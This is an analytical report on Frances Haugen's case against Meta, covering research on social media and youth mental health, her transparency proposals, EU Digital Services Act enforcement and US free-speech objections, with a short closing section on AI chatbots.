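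Haugen's predictions have had mixed results. She told Jahn in April that Meta would not settle until a judge forced it to change, but by the end of August it had settled two major cases without such an order. Congress has not yet followed the courts either. Axios' *Meta settlement highlights Congress deadlock on kids' online safety* (2026) notes that the changes bind only Meta and will not become law. In the same interview with Jahn, Haugen gave an example that conflicts with her view that lawsuits come first. She said Meta announced private accounts for teenagers and new parental controls in autumn 2024 because Australia was talking about banning children from social media. If so, the threat of a law changed Meta's behavior well before any jury verdict did.

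### Meta's own experiments

The most direct comparison between Meta and tobacco companies comes from Meta's own staff. In November 2025 Reuters reported on a court filing by US school districts that described Project Mercury, a study Meta had run with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves less with others. Meta ended the project without publishing the result. One employee worried that if Meta stayed silent, it would look like tobacco companies "doing research and knowing cigs were bad" and keeping it to themselves.

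Meta spokesperson Andy Stone replied that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed. The objection has some merit, because people who give up Facebook know they have, and after years of bad press about it they may expect to feel better. A week without Facebook is also a short test. But Meta could have published the result with those caveats, and independent researchers could then have tried a better design.

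Haugen described other unpublished experiments to Democracy Now! in February 2026. By her account, court documents show that teenagers slept better and felt less stressed when Instagram stopped sending them alerts at night, and that Meta decided against the change because it reduced use of the app by 1%. If her summary is accurate, this is stronger evidence for her case than Project Mercury, because it identifies a particular feature, a remedy and how much the remedy reduced use of the app. Doctors once used crash injuries in a similar way, to work out which part of a car to pad.

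### How the harms compare

Smokers are about 15 to 30 times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. No study of social media has found an increase in risk close to that. Murthy said in his 2023 advisory that adolescents who spend more than three hours a day on social media face double the risk of poor mental health, including symptoms of depression and anxiety. That figure comes from observing teenagers, so the link may exist because unhappy teenagers spend more time online.

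The largest experiment found that leaving Facebook or Instagram slightly improved users' emotional state. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid about 35,000 adult users to leave one of the platforms before the 2020 US election. Some left for six weeks, and the control group left for one. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Facebook result would move an average person from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile. Women under 25 accounted for most of the Instagram effect, which fits Haugen's concern about girls, but the experiment did not include children or measure the effect of growing up with the apps.

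Studies that follow adolescents over time have produced conflicting results on social media and mental health. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) tracked 11,876 American children for three years from age nine or ten. When a child's social media use rose above that child's own average, depressive symptoms tended to be slightly higher a year later, but a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. Qiqi Cheng and colleagues at the University of Manchester followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and found no sign that heavier use led to later anxiety or depression. In a study of about 100,000 Australian pupils, Ben Singh and colleagues (2026) found the best wellbeing among moderate users and worse wellbeing among many heavy users and non-users. This differs from smoking, where nobody has found that a moderate amount is better for the lungs than none.

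In a 2024 *Nature* review of Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation*, the psychologist Candice Odgers wrote that researchers had spent years looking for large effects and had mostly found small, mixed or no associations. Haidt replies that averages over all teenagers and all kinds of screen use hide much greater harm to girls who use social media heavily.

Odgers has the stronger argument about tobacco, since by 1964 the main studies of smoking and lung cancer agreed and the effect was enormous. But lung cancer is rare among people who have never smoked, whereas depression is common among teenagers, so even a modest increase in risk could affect many of them. The New Mexico case does not depend on average effects, because an adult who uses Instagram to exploit a child does obvious harm regardless of how the app affects the typical user's mood.

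### Addiction and compulsive use

Haugen conceded to Democracy Now! that compulsive use of social media is not addiction in the medical sense, but added that children who stop show signs of changed brain chemistry. She supported this only with what parents and teachers notice. The week before, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, had denied in court that users could be clinically addicted.

Medical terms have lagged behind the evidence before. The 1964 Surgeon General's committee was certain that smoking caused cancer, but classed it as a habit and not an addiction. Another Surgeon General reversed that judgement in 1988. Doctors may also come to class social media use as an addiction, but the 1964 committee already had proof that smoking was lethal. The case against platforms relies more on compulsion because the evidence of harm is weaker.

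Jeffrey Wigand, a biochemist, helped reveal in the 1990s that tobacco companies had targeted children and hidden how addictive cigarettes were. He thinks the social media industry is similar. Manor (2026) reports in *‘I always considered social media evil’* that when Wigand learned of the California litigation, his first thought was that social media companies were trying to addict children through advertising. His first-hand knowledge of how a company hides research gives his view weight on corporate conduct, but his view adds no evidence about how much harm the apps do.

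Meta executive Andrew Bosworth had rejected the comparison before Haugen made it. In an internal memo that *The New York Times* published in January 2020, he wrote that likening Facebook to nicotine was offensive to addicts, and that it was probably more like sugar, which most people can enjoy in moderation. Sugar fits the evidence on average harm better than nicotine does, but the comparison is less useful to Meta against the charge of concealment. In the 1960s the American sugar industry secretly paid Harvard scientists for a review that played down sugar's role in heart disease. The public learned of the payment only when researchers found letters about it some 50 years later.

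## Platforms: what Haugen wants disclosed, and what disclosure laws have achieved

Haugen asked the Senate for "full transparency" but gave few details of what Facebook should publish. She was more specific on 25 October 2021, when she spoke to British parliamentarians examining a draft online safety law. The transcript, *Consideration of government’s draft Online Safety Bill* (Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill, 2021), contains most of what she wants disclosed, apart from data for independent researchers.

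Facebook constantly tests changes on small groups of users. Haugen wanted it to publish the results of every experiment, even without saying what each one tested, so that outsiders could see whether it regularly accepts a little more harm for a little more growth. She also suggested that it publish its internal research after a year's delay. For posts, she wanted Facebook to follow Twitter, which then gave outsiders a stream of about 10% of public tweets. Facebook's stream would include posts from private groups once perhaps 10,000 or 25,000 people had seen them. She acknowledged that someone might reveal something sensitive in such a group, but thought it more dangerous to let people believe that a group of that size was private.

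Haugen also wanted a public body that employees could call. She said an American bus driver who sees a danger to the public can call a number posted in the break room, but when she had national security concerns at Facebook, she had no idea whom to tell.

She warned the committee that a company can publish accurate figures and still mislead. Facebook's 97% figure for hate speech was the share of removed posts that its software had found before users reported them. As she recalled from the documents, Facebook removed 3% to 5% of all hate speech. Averages can mislead too, so she proposed grouping users by interest into several hundred anonymous clusters and reporting on each. She said 4% of such clusters in the United States received 80% of the Covid misinformation.

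Disclosure was never her whole programme, since she had already asked the Senate to change Section 230 as well.

### Counting children online at night

By 2023 Haugen was also promoting a more modest idea, which she called "minimum viable queries". Companies would have to publish a few standard statistics that would tell the public a lot without letting academics search raw data. She gave Sullivan the example of a weekly count of children online after 11 pm, midnight, 1 am and 2 am. Lack of sleep contributes to many of children's problems, and she was sure that companies forced to publish the count would soon find ways to help children log off.

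The numbers below are invented. They describe an average night on a platform with 10 million child users, and each row includes every child who was online at any time between that hour and 5 am.

| Online after | Children | Share of child users |
|---|---|---|
| 11 pm | 2,000,000 | 20% |
| Midnight | 1,200,000 | 12% |
| 1 am | 500,000 | 5% |
| 2 am | 200,000 | 2% |

A parent or regulator would learn that one child in twenty is using the app after 1 am. They could compare platforms and ask questions if the figure doubled within a year. The figure would not show whether the same children stay up every night, and it would miss any child who had lied about their age. A platform could also make its figures look better by making less effort to identify children.

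The count also wouldn't show that the app keeps children awake. Some may open it because they already can't sleep. If the midnight figure rose to 1.8 million in July, the cause might be a new feature or the school holidays.

To separate these causes, the platform could pick a million child accounts at random and stop sending alerts to a random half of them after 10 pm. Suppose 25,000 children in the half that still gets alerts are online after 1 am, compared with 20,000 in the other half. Because the split was random, the alerts probably account for the extra 5,000, or a fifth of late use in the group that got them. The experiment would not show how much longer the children slept or whether they felt better. Haugen says Instagram ran a similar experiment, so a published feed of experiment results would be more useful to researchers than the weekly count, though the count is simpler to publish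 and easier for parents to understand.

### The Digital Services Act

In November 2021 Haugen told the European Parliament that the Digital Services Act (DSA), then still a draft, could become a "global gold standard". The DSA is the nearest thing to a test of her proposals. Its strictest duties apply to services with more than 45 million users in the EU, of which there are about 25, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Every year these companies must assess the risks their services create for society, explain what they are doing about those risks, pay an outside firm to audit their compliance, and publish the results.

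Haugen warned the British committee that the law must specify how good a risk assessment has to be, "because Facebook will give you a bad one if it can". The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, has since complained of poor risk assessments. It called Meta's assessment of the risk from children under 13 using its apps "incomplete and arbitrary", according to Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, an article for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate. It also found that the online shop Temu had relied on general information about e-commerce instead of studying its own service.

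The published reports have limits even when companies follow the rules. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) points out that they do not show whether companies are keeping users safe. TikTok, for example, reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but did not make clear what share of all AI-generated videos that was. Facebook's 97% figure had the same flaw. Companies can also ignore critical audits. Pornhub's auditor found for the second year running that the site was failing to protect minors, and Pornhub again refused to check ages across the site.

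Researcher data access comes closest to what Haugen asked for. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, describes two routes in its *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). Researchers apply to the platform itself for data that is already public, such as posts. For internal data, they need a regulator to approve them as "vetted researchers".

A researcher seeking vetted access to a platform's data applies to the regulator in their own country or in the country where the platform has its EU base, which for Meta, TikTok and X is Ireland. The researcher's home regulator can give an opinion, but the regulator in the platform's country decides, according to the European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?* Applicants must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests, show that they can protect the data, and need it to study a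 risk the law covers. If the regulator agrees, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it does not hold the data or that access would endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets.

The vetted route opened on 29 October 2025. By May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had yet received data, according to Brandstätter (2026) in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*. An official said the process was improving. One team, two of whose members had taken part in a pilot project on how the process should work, applied for TikTok data as soon as the application portal appeared. About 80 working days later the Irish regulator told them they had failed five of seven criteria, including proof of independence and data security, as they recount in DSA Observatory's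 *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). Access to public data depends heavily on the company. Bruns reports that X rejects about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about three quarters.

### Fines and preliminary findings

On 5 December 2025 the Commission imposed its first fine under the DSA, €120 million on X, for transparency failures: a misleading paid "blue checkmark", an inadequate archive of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data. heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* reports that X, its sister company xAI and Musk each filed a court challenge in February 2026.

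X has nevertheless promised to give eligible researchers free access to public data, screen their applications faster, and stop using its terms of service to ban them from collecting the data automatically. The Commission accepted this plan in July, although the board of national regulators had judged it insufficient, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has six months to carry out the plan. Researchers may therefore wait until 2027 for access that the law already required when the Commission opened its investigation in 2023.

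The larger fines so far have concerned illegal or unsafe products, which officials can buy and test much as Haugen says people can test cars. Corder (2026) reports in *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine* that Temu received a €200 million fine and AliExpress one of €550 million, the record as of July.

The Commission has also begun to challenge ranking. In February 2026 it issued preliminary findings against TikTok over endless scrolling and other features that it considers addictive, and in July it issued similar findings against Facebook and Instagram. In November it objected to TikTok's main feed for repeatedly showing people videos about sadness, isolation or body image because they had watched similar ones. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time to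 choose videos and to give more weight to what users say they want. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate". In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026), officials said they knew of no earlier enforcement action of this kind anywhere in the world.

The TikTok case only partly supports Haugen's order of events. The Commission opened it in February 2024, 20 months before anyone could apply to become a vetted researcher, so officials acted without waiting for independent science. But they could legally demand information from the company and compare what they found with TikTok's own risk assessments, which had identified some of the same problems. A regulator therefore inspected the company before any changes were proposed, as Haugen would expect, but independent researchers have so far contributed much less than she hoped.

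Disclosure has also failed to make Meta fix a problem that Meta itself had described. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had done too little about scam advertisements. That risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). On 30 November the Commission had accepted binding promises from Meta on how users report illegal content and appeal against moderation decisions, but those promises do not cover ranking.

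Haugen told Sullivan in 2023 that the prospect of heavy fines would stop companies from seeing their safety staff as merely a cost. By 2026 she thought Europe was making too little use of its powers. The enforcement record mostly supports that view. Under the DSA, the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but its cases against TikTok's and Meta's feeds remain preliminary. However, a rushed decision that a court later overturned would not help her cause. X's challenge will be the first court test of a DSA fine.

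### The American free-speech objection

A similar law in the United States would face a First Amendment objection that the car-safety laws did not. Unlike a car or a cigarette, a feed is a selection of other people's speech, and the First Amendment may protect a platform's choices as it protects a newspaper editor's. The judges and scholars who developed this argument were not answering Haugen, but it is relevant to her comparison.

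In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that restricted how platforms moderate posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. Justice Elena Kagan nevertheless wrote for the majority that platforms express themselves when they arrange posts according to their own standards. She left open whether this applies to feeds that respond only to how users behave. Engagement-based ranking nearly fits that description, but Facebook also removes or demotes posts that break its rules, so its feed probably has at least some First Amendment protection.

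A law requiring platforms to disclose facts is easier to defend than one requiring them to show or remove posts. Under a 1985 Supreme Court ruling on lawyers' advertising, the government may require businesses to state "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services if the burden is not too great. Courts disagree about how broadly this rule applies. A federal appeals court upheld most of Florida's general disclosure requirements in 2022, and the Supreme Court left that part of the ruling alone.

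In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), another appeals court blocked part of a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court thought the law forced companies to give opinions on contested political questions. California agreed in 2025 not to enforce those provisions. In a separate 2024 case, the same court blocked a California requirement that companies assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. That requirement resembled the DSA's risk assessments, so courts might also block the European law if Congress copied it unchanged.

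Haugen's late-night count would be easier to defend because platforms would only have to report a number, not judge what counts as hateful or harmful. Warning labels are harder to defend. In November 2025 a federal judge blocked a Colorado law that required platforms to show young users notices about social media's effects on their health, which scientists still dispute. Another court had upheld graphic warnings on cigarette packets in 2024 because the facts about smoking were settled. Campaigners therefore need strong evidence to justify a warning, but the companies hold much of the data that could provide it.

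Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, argues that even neutral-looking transparency laws threaten free speech. To check whether a platform has reported truthfully, officials have to investigate its editorial decisions, and they can use those investigations to punish a platform whose decisions they dislike. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford supports such laws. He helped to develop the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, under which a federal agency would approve research projects and platforms would have to supply the data. Senators introduced it in 2022 and again in 2023, but it did not pass. Goldman's worry applies most strongly to reports about moderation, where politicians have clear preferences, and much less to a count of children using a platform at 1 am.

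Tobacco companies have defeated a disclosure law on different grounds. A 1996 Massachusetts law required them to list the ingredients of each cigarette brand and allowed the state to publish the lists if it thought this might benefit public health. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court ruled that publication would destroy the companies' trade secrets without compensation, which the Constitution forbids. The recipes stayed secret, although anyone could buy a cigarette and test its smoke, as Haugen says.

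The ruling would matter most for a public feed of Facebook's experiments, since competitors could learn from the results. It poses less of a problem for confidential access. Since 2009, federal law has required cigarette makers to give ingredient lists to the Food and Drug Administration, which must protect trade secrets. The DSA similarly lets vetted researchers see data that the public can't.

### Changing the design instead of judging posts

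Haugen told the British committee that people had wrongly portrayed her as a plant who wanted more censorship. She said many of the remedies in Facebook's own documents do not require deciding which ideas are good or bad. Suppose Alice posts something, Bob shares it, Carol shares Bob's version, and it reaches Dan. Facebook could switch off Dan's share button, so he would have to copy and paste the post to pass it on. Haugen said this would reduce misinformation as much as Facebook's whole fact-checking programme and would work in every language. She also wanted very large groups to supply their own moderators.

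American courts are usually more tolerant of rules that apply to all posts regardless of content. A rule that slows sharing would still slow true and urgent posts along with false ones, and a court might ask whether a government chose the rule because of the ideas it expected to suppress. The argument also concerns what regulators may do after they have the data, so it does not answer Goldman's objection to making companies disclose it.

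Robby Soave, a senior editor at the libertarian magazine Reason, pressed Haugen on speech, parental responsibility and Section 230 in October 2026. Reason reports that he asked whether platforms should be responsible for stopping users from organising around false or extreme beliefs. This is a difficulty for her position, because if the law made platforms liable for what they recommend, a cautious company might bury lawful but unpopular views to avoid being sued.

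Her best answer is that letting people form a group is different from recommending it to strangers. The British committee's chair cited a press report that 60% of people who joined Facebook groups promoting extremist content did so on Facebook's recommendation. Congress could protect the group and still hold the platform responsible for recommending it.

Courts are divided over that distinction. In August 2024 a federal appeals court used *Moody* against TikTok in a case about a ten-year-old girl who died after attempting a "blackout challenge" that the app had recommended. The court reasoned that if recommendations are TikTok's own expression, they are not other people's speech, so Section 230 does not cover them. Another appeals court reached the opposite result for Facebook in 2025. Haugen's proposed change to Section 230 would settle whether the law covers recommendations, though the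 First Amendment could still protect some of them.

Her position on children seems to have softened. In 2021 she encouraged the Senate to raise the minimum age for Facebook's apps from 13 to 16 or 18, according to Insurance Journal's *If Facebook Is the Problem, Is a Social Media Regulator the Fix?* In the interview with Soave, she argued against sweeping bans on social media for minors.

### Critics who want more than disclosure

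European digital-rights campaigners make the opposite criticism from Soave's, that disclosure leaves too much power with the companies. EDRi, a network of such groups, welcomed the fine against X as "long overdue" in *EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X* (2025). But while the EU was drafting the DSA, EDRi campaigned against tracking-based advertising and for rules that would let users of one network communicate with users of another, so that people could leave Facebook without losing touch with their friends there. Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member of the European Parliament until 2024, criticised the final DSA deal because it gave users neither a right to use services anonymously nor a general way to refuse tracking-based advertising.

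The DSA does restrict the business model in some ways. It bans advertising that targets children by profiling them, and it makes the largest platforms offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. But users have to choose that feed, and the law doesn't require social networks to connect with one another. EDRi and Breyer are right that a company could publish everything Haugen asks for and still make its money from tracking and attention. The November findings against TikTok partly address their criticism, because they would require the company to change how it selects videos for its main feed.

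### From platforms to AI

Haugen has briefly extended her argument to artificial intelligence. In 2023 she told Sullivan that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, would require "very similar conversations" because they too are opaque to outsiders. In 2026 she raised concerns about AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. That October she called support for whistleblowers the best hope of reining in AI, according to Here & Now's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen says helping whistleblowers is the best hope* (2026). The EU has brought ChatGPT under the DSA's strictest duties. Bruns notes that the EU had to classify the chatbot as a search engine because the law has no category for AI services.
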